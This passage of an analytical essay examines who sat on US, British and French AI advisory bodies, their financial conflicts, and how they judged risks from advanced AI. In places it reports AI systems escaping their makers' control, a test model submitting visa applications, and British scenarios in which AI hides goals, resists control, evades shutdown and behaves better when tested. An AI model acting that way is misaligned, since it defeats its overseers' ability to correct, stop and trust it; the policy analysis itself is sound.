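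Not all of Schmidt's interests lay in beating China. In 2019 his private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund with ties to Chinese AI companies, according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an article by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that often criticizes technology companies. The investment makes it less likely that he wanted only to profit from the commission's warnings, but it also shows how little the public could know about his finances while he was advising on the rivalry with China.

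### The commission's reply

In the commission's defence, Work told Guyer that members watched for conflicts of interest at their meetings and kept the discussion away from particular commercial interests. Horvitz told Defense One (2021) that the commission had also consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with private companies. VentureBeat reported that Horvitz and Moore abstained on two chapters, one on the foundations of future defence and one on speeding up AI innovation. It did not report any abstention by Schmidt, Catz or Jassy.

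The commission also had a practical reason to include people from these companies, because a few firms were building the most capable systems and a panel of outsiders might have made basic mistakes about cost, talent or computing power. Lighthill's critics had complained that he was such an outsider. But companies can explain their technology in a briefing, as they did in many of the closed meetings, so the need for their knowledge does not show that their executives had to vote on the advice or that an investor had to lead the panel.

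The law gives only limited protection against such conflicts of interest. As Warren explained, commissioners counted as special government employees, whom criminal law bars from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Federal ethics rules generally do not treat a broad policy for a large and varied group as a particular matter. A member could therefore break the law by helping to award Rebellion a contract, yet might be free to recommend billions of dollars for AI in general. In December 2022 Warren was still asking whether the Pentagon had granted Schmidt any waivers or asked him to sell any assets, which suggests that the ethics review, whatever it involved, did little to reassure outsiders.

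The evidence proves that Schmidt had large financial interests in military AI while he chaired the commission, and that he proposed content for its reports. It does not prove that the interests caused the proposals, or that a different chairman would have recommended less spending. Schmidt had argued for more military AI since at least 2016, and Congress had asked for ways to advance the technology. The Defense Science Board had reached similar conclusions about speed under other chairmen. Stronger proof would be an email in which Schmidt pushed for something that helped one of his companies in particular, over the objections of staff or other members, but EPIC has not highlighted any record of that kind.

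### What Congress enacted

Congress began using the commission's advice before the final report was finished. The defence act for the 2021 fiscal year gave the deputy secretary of defence oversight of the Pentagon's AI centre and set up a task force to plan shared computing for academic researchers. Both measures followed ideas in the commission's earlier reports, though universities had also lobbied for the computing plan.

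The biggest related law was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided about $52 billion for the chip industry and a 25% tax credit, smaller than the 40% the commission wanted. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues from meeting records, lobbying disclosures and other documents that Schmidt and his associates played a major role in shaping the legislation, and that his investments could benefit. But chipmakers had also been lobbying for it, and a worldwide chip shortage during the pandemic had strengthened the case for it by making cars harder to buy. These other pressures make it harder to document how much difference Schmidt made than to document his role.

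The commission's influence is clearest where lawmakers named it. The Senate's version of the defence bill for 2023 included $75 million for "implementing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommendations". That is a tiny fraction of the $32 billion a year the commission wanted for research, which Congress never came close to providing. The recommendation on nuclear weapons was more successful. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

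### The private successor

On 5 October 2021, as the commission was closing, Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to keep making recommendations on technology and American competitiveness. Work joined the board, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), and much of the commission's staff moved to the new organization. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt was still SCSP's chairman and main funder, and that SCSP was a subsidiary of his family's private foundation.

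The SCSP resembles the commission in subject and style, but it is not a science advisory body in the sense used here, because no government asked for its advice. FACA and the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to it, so a group like EPIC could not sue for Schmidt's emails today or insist on attending a meeting. According to the SCSP's *Who We Are*, its chief of staff is Angela Arriola Ponmakha, who was responsible for ensuring that the commission complied with FACA.

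In October 2025 the SCSP announced a task force on AI and jobs with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Senators from both parties praised it, among them Mark Warner, who had appointed Darby to the commission. The SCSP's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out in December 2026, two months later than planned. It found that AI had not caused mass unemployment and that the early signs were mixed. Entry-level hiring had stalled in some fields, for reasons economists still dispute. The report also predicted that AI would change the tasks within jobs before it changed the number of jobs.

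The task force made 19 recommendations, which it wanted governments and companies to design or carry out within 12 to 24 months. It proposed that the Bureau of Labor Statistics combine data from companies, states and schools to track AI's effects on work. It also wanted governments to set thresholds for how bad the labour market could get before help for workers started automatically. This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, because people can agree on how to respond to layoffs even if they disagree about whether layoffs are coming.

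Other recommendations would probably increase demand for Nvidia's products. They include more shared computing centres for students and workers, and subsidized AI accounts for students and small businesses. The task force expected companies and philanthropists to lead the subsidy scheme, so Nvidia and its customers might bear some of the cost. Nvidia's name is on the report, so its interest is at least easy to see.

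## What membership and commissions show about civilian advice in Washington

The White House has sought broad advice on AI at least three times in ten years. It turned to a committee of government officials in 2016, a council made up mostly of academics in 2024, and a council made up almost entirely of technology executives in 2026. The members' names are public for all three. If membership decides what advisers conclude, the three groups' advice should differ in ways that match who took part. But the questions they were asked also changed, which makes the comparison harder.

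### The officials' report of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the executive branch. In May 2016 it set up a subcommittee on AI, chaired by Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies took part, from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Social Security Administration, along with seven White House offices. Every member represented part of the government, so this was not a science advisory body in the sense used here. Outsiders contributed through five public workshops and 161 written comments.

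In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* defined general AI as a future system that behaves with apparent intelligence "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". This is close to the usual definition of AGI. JASON added long-term goals and intent a few months later.

The officials expected general AI to take "at least decades" and thought it very unlikely within 20 years, or before late 2036. They reasoned that each narrow system seemed to need its own methods, that attempts to broaden such systems had made little headway, and that the field had long been too optimistic. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

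The officials called their estimate the consensus of private-sector experts, but some of their own evidence suggested more disagreement. In a footnote, they said expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. They also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. If "very unlikely" means a 10% chance by 2036, that chance would have to rise by at least 40 percentage points in four years to match those researchers' view, and the report doesn't explain such a jump. The officials may have distrusted the survey, whose predictions they called highly uncertain.

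They also described the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good had written about in 1965, and the fear that it could leave people extinct or no longer in control. They concluded that such worries "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. They said the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on longer-term ones.

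This is a better argument than JASON's because it does not require the fears to be wrong. It works for measures that are useful either way, such as training more people in AI safety, but less well for measures that make sense only if the danger is real, such as an international limit on the most powerful systems. A limit like that could take many years to negotiate, so the officials' confidence that such measures could wait still depended on their estimate of the timing.

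They did want someone to watch for signs that the estimate was wrong. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone:

- one system that handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine housecleaning as well as a person
- one method that does work which used to require several different methods
- a solution to a specific technical problem, such as letting a program that has learned to translate English into Spanish use that knowledge to write poetry in Russian

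Three of the report's 23 recommendations dealt with this kind of monitoring. The subcommittee was to report to senior officials on milestones, the government was to follow progress in other countries, and companies were to tell the government about their own progress. The officials warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. They recommended only that the subcommittee "consider" informing the public when appropriate.

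Most of the other recommendations concerned AI already in use or close to it. The officials wanted more basic research, a study of AI's effects on jobs, rules for self-driving cars and drones, and a single government policy on autonomous weapons. They also wanted agencies to have evidence that AI systems are fair before using them to make decisions about people. They asked professional societies to help turn AI safety engineering into a mature field, and JASON later asked the Pentagon to do much the same.

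President Obama held similar views. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a magazine interview with him. Obama said that general AI was still a reasonably long way away and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He also saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general AI was coming. The officials worked for Obama, so they may have followed his lead, he may have followed theirs, or both may have listened to the same experts.

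In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard objected to a passage in the report that compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. He thought the arrival of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that the White House's experts knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, though the report's candour about extinction in other passages counts somewhat against this.

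No company executive sat on the subcommittee, yet it reached a conclusion about general AI that an AI company could easily accept. Evidently, a panel can treat long-term risk as a minor matter even without members from industry. But industry's opinion still reached the officials, who adopted what they took to be the private sector's consensus.

### The council's AI report of 2024

PCAST, the president's science council, consists of outsiders. Under Joe Biden, it started a working group on generative AI in May 2023, according to an unsigned online timeline, *PCAST*. Some members briefed Biden on AI that September (McKenzie, 2024, *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*). In his October executive order on AI, Biden asked the council to report on how AI could help research on "major societal and global challenges".

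PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) names the ten council members who drafted it. The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led the group. They and three other members were academics, and the remaining five worked for 3M, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google Cloud. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had also sat on the NSCAI. Only six of the full council's 28 members worked for companies, but five of those six joined the AI group, so companies had about a fifth of the council's seats and half of the group's. This difference probably reflects who knew most about AI, but the council's overall membership doesn't show it.

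The report was strongly positive about AI in science, describing uses in the search for new materials, chip design, weather forecasting, drug discovery and several other fields. It also warned of wrong or misleading results, bias from skewed training data, threats to privacy and intellectual property, heavy energy use, and malicious use by "nefarious actors". Neither the letter to Biden nor the list of limitations in the executive summary mentioned loss of control, and none of the five main findings was about it.

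PCAST's remit explains this omission better than its membership does. *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), the council's minutes, records Tao reminding his colleagues that the executive order had assigned AI's effects on national security, education and jobs to other bodies. A council drawn from other fields might also have written mostly about laboratories if given the same instructions.

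The minutes reveal much more than a list of names, because they record who made which point. The council met on 23 April 2024 and livestreamed the meeting. Frances Arnold, a chemist and co-chair, asked how to secure openly shared AI models. William Dally of Nvidia answered that developers could sign a model cryptographically, so users would know nobody had altered it. A signature protects users against tampering, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the original model to cause harm. Horvitz said that the White House and the standards institute would consider new ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous germ.

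William Press, a computer scientist and biologist, told the council that he had used a language model to write a program for analysing census data. When he asked the model how to check the program for bias, it wrote a second program to do so. He took this as a sign that AI tools could check their own work without a human's pride of ownership. Tao preferred independent checks, such as software that verifies a mathematical proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

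Dally also warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI because it was investing too little. He urged immediate funding for the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing power, data and models. The plan would require a lot of chips, which Dally's employer sells. But the university members had an interest in it too, because academics would get the computing power. The two academics who led the group had recommended the plan before Dally spoke. All the members at the meeting then approved the report, and MeriTalk described the vote as unanimous. Because everyone there stood to gain from the plan in some way, their agreement on it is weak evidence of either bias or merit.

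The membership list also leaves out people who influenced the work without joining the group. PCAST's slides for *Supercharging Research* (2024) list some of the people it consulted, including Ben Buchanan of the National Security Council, three members of a separate federal advisory committee on AI, and a representative of the BBC.

### The council of 2026

On 25 March 2026 the White House named 13 members to Donald Trump's new council, nearly all of them current or former heads of large technology companies. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on earlier councils, including Trump's first, the members from companies had usually been top scientists or engineers rather than chief executives.

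| Council | Members | From universities | From companies | Current chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 15 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Biden, April 2024 | 28 | 18, including retired staff | 6 | 2 |
| Trump's second term, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 8 |

The only academic is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He also co-founded a quantum computing company, so every member has some business interest. R&D World (2026) reviewed the members' links to AI a few days after the announcement.

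| Member | Position | Reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Nearly 90% of $216 billion in yearly revenue comes from data centres and AI |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Record data centre revenue of $16.6 billion |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell Technologies | More than $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | $37 billion spent on AI infrastructure |
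| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google | Came out of retirement in 2023 to work on Google's AI |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman, Oracle | Oracle has an infrastructure deal with OpenAI worth over $300 billion |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair, Oracle | The same deal |
| Marc Andreessen | Partner, Andreessen Horowitz | The firm has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase | Co-founded a fund that invests in cryptocurrency and AI |
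| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | Plans to supply nuclear power for Meta's data centres |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Data centres' demand for electricity helps the company attract money |
| David Friedberg | Chief executive, The Production Board | None reported; invests in farming and biotechnology |
| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | None reported; his company works on quantum computing |

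The five richest members were together worth about $874 billion on 30 March. Smaller fortunes can depend even more on AI. DeWitte's stake in Oklo is much smaller than Zuckerberg's fortune, but a drop in demand for data centres might hurt him more. R&D World valued his shares at about $513 million in its text and $981 million in its table, but only the first figure matches the share count and price it gives.

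The administration presented the council as a way to keep the country ahead. David Sacks, a co-chair of the council and the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said its advice would help ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. His co-chair, Michael Kratsios, promised attention to keeping that lead and to how new technologies would affect American workers. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) gives the aim as "strengthening American leadership".

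If a council's purpose is to win a commercial race, it makes sense to choose business leaders who have won such races. They know what a data centre costs, how long it takes to build and which government rules get in the way. A chief executive also has access to company information that an academic would have to request. These are reasons to have several business leaders on a council, but they hardly explain why it needs only one university scientist.

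Those strengths matter less for judging whether a product is dangerous. A chief executive has less time than a head of research to learn how a system fails, and more to lose from discussing those failures in public. Nobody on the list is known mainly for work on AI safety or biological weapons. The White House can still fill these gaps, since it promised in March to appoint more members soon.

### The risk assessment

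In October the administration gave the council that job. Reports had described AI systems escaping their makers' control, and in September Trump had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. He then created a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and called it the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

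The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and decided to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning tools that could help make either a medicine or a weapon
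- "model control and accountability"

The third area matters most to the history of this advice, because the officials of 2016 had advised against letting fears of uncontrollable machines drive policy and the council of 2024 had been asked about something else. However, the wording is vague. "Control" could mean whether people can stop a system copying itself across the internet, or only whether a company keeps good records of who uses its products. The members can probably decide how serious a risk the term covers.

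They will also be judging companies they own, run or invest in. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) lists the accord's signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brin co-founded Google, and Zuckerberg and Huang run Meta and Nvidia. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, which is also one of Oracle's largest partners. At least four of the six companies have a close link to someone on the council. The conflict-of-interest law that applied to Schmidt at the NSCAI may not restrict the members much either, because this report is also about broad policy.

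PCAST does not appear to have published the assessment by early December 2026. The task force's own 120-day deadline falls around 12 February 2027, but it is unclear from the announcements whether the council must also finish by then.

On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Under the accord, which is not binding, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and to set up internal controls on their models by set deadlines. These steps overlap with the council's third topic, so its assessment may arrive too late to influence the first decisions about it. The assessment could still affect later decisions, particularly whether the government replaces voluntary promises with rules. Participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or regulations, according to a White House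 account that Stan cites.

### What the names can prove

A membership list is good evidence of who had the chance to speak. Combined with public information about the members' finances, it also shows who could gain or lose from the advice. The March 2026 list leaves no reasonable doubt that people with large stakes in AI dominated the council when the White House announced it. This evidence does not depend on leaked emails or a lawsuit, as the similar evidence about the NSCAI partly did.

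The council's membership cannot show what its members will recommend. Lisa Su, who is on the council again, was in the 2024 working group that called for outside checks on AI's results and protection for private data. Catz was one of the technology executives on the NSCAI, which wanted more spending on AI but also more testing. A company may also have reasons to support oversight. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the government's AI testing centre more money, perhaps because an official test would reassure customers or burden smaller competitors.

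Comparing the three bodies does not isolate the effect of membership, because the remit also changed, from AI in general, to AI in scientific research, to three particular risks. The panel with the strongest ties to industry also received the question that bears most directly on catastrophe. If its report has more on loss of control than the other two did, the most likely reason is that the panel was asked about it.

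A report that found serious dangers and called for binding limits would still be fairly convincing, because the members would be arguing against their own short-term interests. A reassuring report would be harder to interpret, because the risks might be small or the members might have been unable to see them clearly. Outsiders would need the evidence behind the conclusions to tell which.

### Other sources of advice

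Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, lists recent work by the National Academies, whose ALPAC committee reviewed machine translation in 1966. In 2025 the Academies published one study on AI and the future of work and another on AI in the life sciences. The second found that AI tools could improve American biosecurity, but that the country would need monitoring and other safeguards against misuse. In 2026 a "rapid expert consultation" on cybersecurity concluded that AI would raise the risks in the near term, but could strengthen security in the long run if governments and companies invested and coordinated their efforts.

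These studies cover two of the three subjects that the task force gave to PCAST, so they will allow a rough test of the council's independence. If the council repeated the Academies' hopeful long-run finding about cybersecurity but left out the near-term danger, readers could ask why. None of the studies on Kearney's list is about controlling AI models, so the third subject, where the members' interests are most directly involved, has no similar check.

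The government also has its own source of technical evidence, a small centre in the Department of Commerce that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, after two changes of name, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the account is plausible but unconfirmed. The story gives no example of anyone changing a test result.

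The centre was already in a weak position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of the standards institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

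Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre could become more influential and less independent at the same time. Publishing its results would help to settle the matter, since outside experts could compare them with their own. But the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August and kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

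PCAST has no laboratory, so its members will need test results from this centre, outside evaluators or the companies to assess whether people can control the latest models. If they use the centre's unpublished work, the public will have to trust both the White House office that oversees the centre's testers and a council whose members sell much of what it tests.

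## How advisers in Britain, France, the EU and China judged the same question

In 2016 and early 2017, while White House officials and JASON were writing about general AI, advisers in Britain and France were studying the same advances in machine learning. The British advisers wrote about bias, privacy and jobs in their report. In theirs, the French advisers discussed fears of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and called its near-term arrival a fantasy. By 2023, British government scientists had concluded that the evidence was not enough to rule out an existential threat. Experts in the European Union and China also mentioned the long-term danger in official texts, usually in only a sentence or two.

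### Britain's 2016 report on decisions

The Government Office for Science, which serves Britain's chief scientific adviser, is part of the government but consults outsiders widely. Its report *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making* (2016) grew out of a seminar at the British Academy that February. Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, chaired the seminar with Mark Sedwill, the senior official at the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing and immigration.

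The project's aim was to understand the legal and ethical problems that would arise if the government used machine learning, and it covered only the next three to five years. The office spoke to lawyers, social scientists, companies that sold AI to the public sector, Microsoft's machine intelligence group and computer scientists at Cambridge.

Unfair decisions were one of the office's main concerns. A program trained on a university's past admissions, for example, would repeat the prejudices of earlier admissions staff. The office also saw a problem with the usual remedy, keeping a "human in the loop". Officials who never question the machine's advice provide no oversight, but they may look reckless if they overrule it, especially if the decision turns out badly. The Defense Science Board had the same concern about commanders that year.

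Walport and Sedwill listed possible safeguards, including professional certification for people who write algorithms, an ombudsman to help citizens challenge decisions, and agreed methods of auditing. None of these was government policy. They also thought it might be necessary to hold chief executives responsible for decisions made by their companies' algorithms.

Their chapter on risks doesn't mention general AI, loss of control or extinction, probably because the remit covered only the next five years and so left out dangers that experts might have expected later. The American officials had a broader remit and did discuss general AI that autumn. In one remark, the British office anticipated later worries about control. It expected that people would need AI tools to monitor other AI systems, and asked, "who watches the watchers?"

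### The British paper on frontier AI

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety, for which it published a discussion paper (UK government, 2023). The expert panel that reviewed the paper included Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The government said in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that the summit would focus on risks at the frontier of AI. Having just invited other governments to discuss dangerous AI, it would have been embarrassed by advice that there was little to discuss, so it had an interest in taking the risks seriously.

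The Government Office for Science contributed an annex, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), which it had prepared between April and September. The annex's acknowledgements list 50 people, 15 of whom worked for companies that develop AI, including seven at Google DeepMind. The list also includes researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and academics who study AI's present effects on society.

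Unlike the NSCAI, the office warned readers about its sources' incentives. It wrote that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in that view, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investors and users. Independent experts mostly could not examine those models.

The experts the office consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first AGI, and some thought it would never come. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the year by which human-level AI was judged 50% likely had ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts' dates reflected a disagreement about method. Some thought more computing power and data would be enough to give existing designs new abilities. Others thought this approach would reach its limits and further progress would need new designs, algorithms and hardware.

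The office then declined to base its assessment on AGI. It reasoned that a system that far surpassed people at some tasks but failed at others could be dangerous, even though nobody would call it AGI. This avoids the main weakness in JASON's 2017 argument, which was to infer from the slow progress of AGI research that people had little to fear.

### What the office concluded about existential risk

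For AI to threaten humanity's existence, the office wrote, a model would first need some control over important systems, such as weapons or financial markets. It would then have to manipulate them while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The office described three ways this might happen:

- **Misalignment:** a self-improving system pursues the goal people gave it in a way that harms them, and avoids correction or being switched off.
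- **A single point of failure:** one company gets so far ahead that its model controls, or underlies, many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance:** people hand over more and more control until they depend irreversibly on systems they don't understand.

Only the first requires a machine that resists its operators. In the other two, ordinary commercial decisions create the danger, which makes both easier to reconcile with the office's earlier concern about officials who defer to a computer.

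Experts agreed more about which abilities would be risky than about when, or whether, they would appear. The risky abilities they named were autonomy, evading shutdown, cooperation with other capable AI systems, self-improvement and situational awareness. A model with situational awareness might detect that it was being tested and behave better than in use. Experts disagreed about whether such abilities could emerge without anyone designing them, and whether engineers could build a reliable off switch.

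The office concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. It added that many experts considered the risk very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it, while others feared the debate would distract from more certain harms. The office's conclusion is weak on its own, because evidence can rarely rule out anything about a technology that doesn't exist yet. But unlike JASON, the British office treated uncertainty as a reason to prepare. It suggested, for example, that governments could require companies to report the training of very large models.

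### Five futures for 2030

The paper also contained five scenarios, so that officials could test policies against several futures rather than one forecast. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office chose them. The office picked five factors that were both important and uncertain: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it and how well countries would cooperate. For each factor, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations. This left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

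Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a fuller account, scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | What it assumes | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers build autonomous agents that pursue goals with little regard for side effects | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Large technology firms control reliable narrow systems that replace many workers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
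| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, make fraud and other misuse too common for the authorities to handle | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company launches what it calls an AGI, which passes the agreed safety checks | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress slows, errors persist and investors turn to other technologies | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

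The fourth scenario comes closest to the classic fear of superintelligence, yet it scores 4 for safety. Companies have worked on safety measures throughout the 2020s, but evaluators can't tell whether the system recognizes their tests and is hiding something. Some researchers also worry that it could improve its own code until nobody can control it. The scenario is useful to policymakers because it describes a system that could pass its tests without being safe.

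Two rules made all five scenarios gloomy. The office left out any new action by the British government, because the scenarios were meant for testing possible actions, and it excluded futures that were mostly benign. Readers therefore can't use the scenarios to judge how likely trouble is. The rules may also have affected the public discussions that the office commissioned. Participants cared more about safety than about capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, but they had been discussing futures chosen for their problems.

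The office admitted that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have missed some evidence. The government did not publish the fuller account, dated January 2024, until April 2025. Summaries of the scenarios had been public since October 2023, so the delay mainly kept back the scores and the findings from the public discussions.

### The British update of 2026

In June 2026 the office replaced the scenarios. It now wrote that, without government intervention, AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential harms". In the most extreme new scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task from 2029. This AI has picked up hidden goals during training, including resisting control, and has gained significant control over critical systems while the United States and China race each other.

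A milder scenario, Open Frontier, may show more about how the office's thinking had changed. It has the lowest capability score, which still means AI much better than that of 2026. Yet operators lose control of some systems, which gather resources and evade shutdown. In 2023 the office had described systems escaping control only in scenarios with the highest capability score.

New evidence is one likely reason for the change. The office cited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which had measured how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the best models could complete about half the time. The figure rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. The office also had a new partner, the government's AI Security Institute, whose job is to study dangers of this kind. The institute may have drawn attention to risks that others had neglected, or it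 may have given those risks more weight than another partner would have.

The update also has a more hopeful scenario than any in the first set. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work but people stay involved, the economy booms and allied countries agree on safety standards. The office considered the scenarios plausible but gave no probabilities for any of them, so readers can't tell how worried it was.

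### France's answer to superintelligence

The French parliament's science office, OPECST, is made up of deputies and senators. They can consult a scientific council and hold hearings, but they write the reports themselves, so OPECST is not quite a science advisory body in the sense used here. The Senate's economic affairs committee asked it to study AI in February 2016. OPECST adopted the resulting report unanimously in March 2017, according to a summary of the report by de Ganay and Gillot.

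The French report *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified AI"; de Ganay and Gillot, 2017) treated loss of control and superintelligence as separate problems, which neither JASON nor the Defense Science Board had done clearly. Claude de Ganay, a conservative deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a Socialist senator, visited Google's headquarters and DARPA, and met Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made that subject famous.

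They took the first problem seriously. They described an ongoing French study of how AI might cause a military crisis without any wish to do harm and without understanding its surroundings. A series of human choices and automatic steps, each harmless alone, could become dangerous together. They wrote that people must always be able to stop a robot or AI system. They mentioned Google's work on a "red button" for systems that might learn to prevent their own interruption, and called for more research.

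De Ganay and Gillot were much more sceptical about superintelligence. They wrote that it made no sense to deny that it was possible, but that nobody could show scientifically when it would arrive. In *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, the official English summary of their report, they called the long-run threat "uncertain" and the idea that it was imminent "just a fantasy". They also complained that the open letter of January 2015, which JASON's sponsor had cited, offered no serious argument for its warning.

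The two politicians were sceptical partly because they thought AI remained narrow, and like JASON they gave AlphaGo as an example. They also argued that human thought involves emotions and a body, and so is more than calculation.

They also found the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment persuasive. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a book of rules for answering Chinese sentences. The replies make sense to a Chinese speaker outside, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise simulate understanding without having any.

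The argument may be right about understanding, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The person in the room still gives good answers, and a machine that gave equally good answers about how to break into a power grid could do great damage without understanding anything. In the politicians' own example of a military crisis, the AI is also dangerous without having any intentions.

Their claim about timing also goes further than their reasoning supports. If nobody can predict when a superintelligence will arrive, nobody can be sure it will not arrive soon. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, had warned them that it might come sooner than people expected.

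They drew reassurance partly from people who worked for AI companies. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had written that many catastrophe scenarios came from people who did not know the field's limits, and managers at IBM and Google preferred to speak of machines that extend human intelligence. Six years later the British office was suspicious of company experts because they had something to gain by claiming AGI was near. A company may want both to calm politicians who are considering regulation and to excite investors, so neither kind of statement is reliable by itself.

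The first of OPECST's 15 proposals was to avoid excessive legal constraints on AI research. De Ganay and Gillot argued that strict limits would hurt the national interest because France was strong in the field and could lose its advantage. The last proposal was to watch for sensational and alarmist uses of the idea of AI. De Ganay and Gillot also wanted safe, transparent and fair algorithms, training in ethics and a national institute to lead public debate. Much of this agrees with the American advice of the time but, unlike the Americans, they treated the public's fear as a problem in its own right and proposed television programmes and publicity campaigns to reduce it.

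### OPECST after ChatGPT

According to the record of a meeting at the Assemblée nationale, the governing bodies of both houses asked for a new study after chatbots became popular. Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) delivered it in November 2024 as *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle*. The summary, OPECST's *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), opened by describing AI as a spectre that fed both "irrational anxieties" and excessive expectations, so the tone had changed little since 2017.

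The experts had given the rapporteurs contradictory advice. In OPECST's *Où va l'IA* (2026), the record of a hearing that April, Alexandre Sabatou recalled that LeCun had expected progress to slow sharply, like a digger hitting granite, while Bengio had told them that AGI might arrive very soon. Both men had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of research, so the politicians could not choose between them on qualifications.

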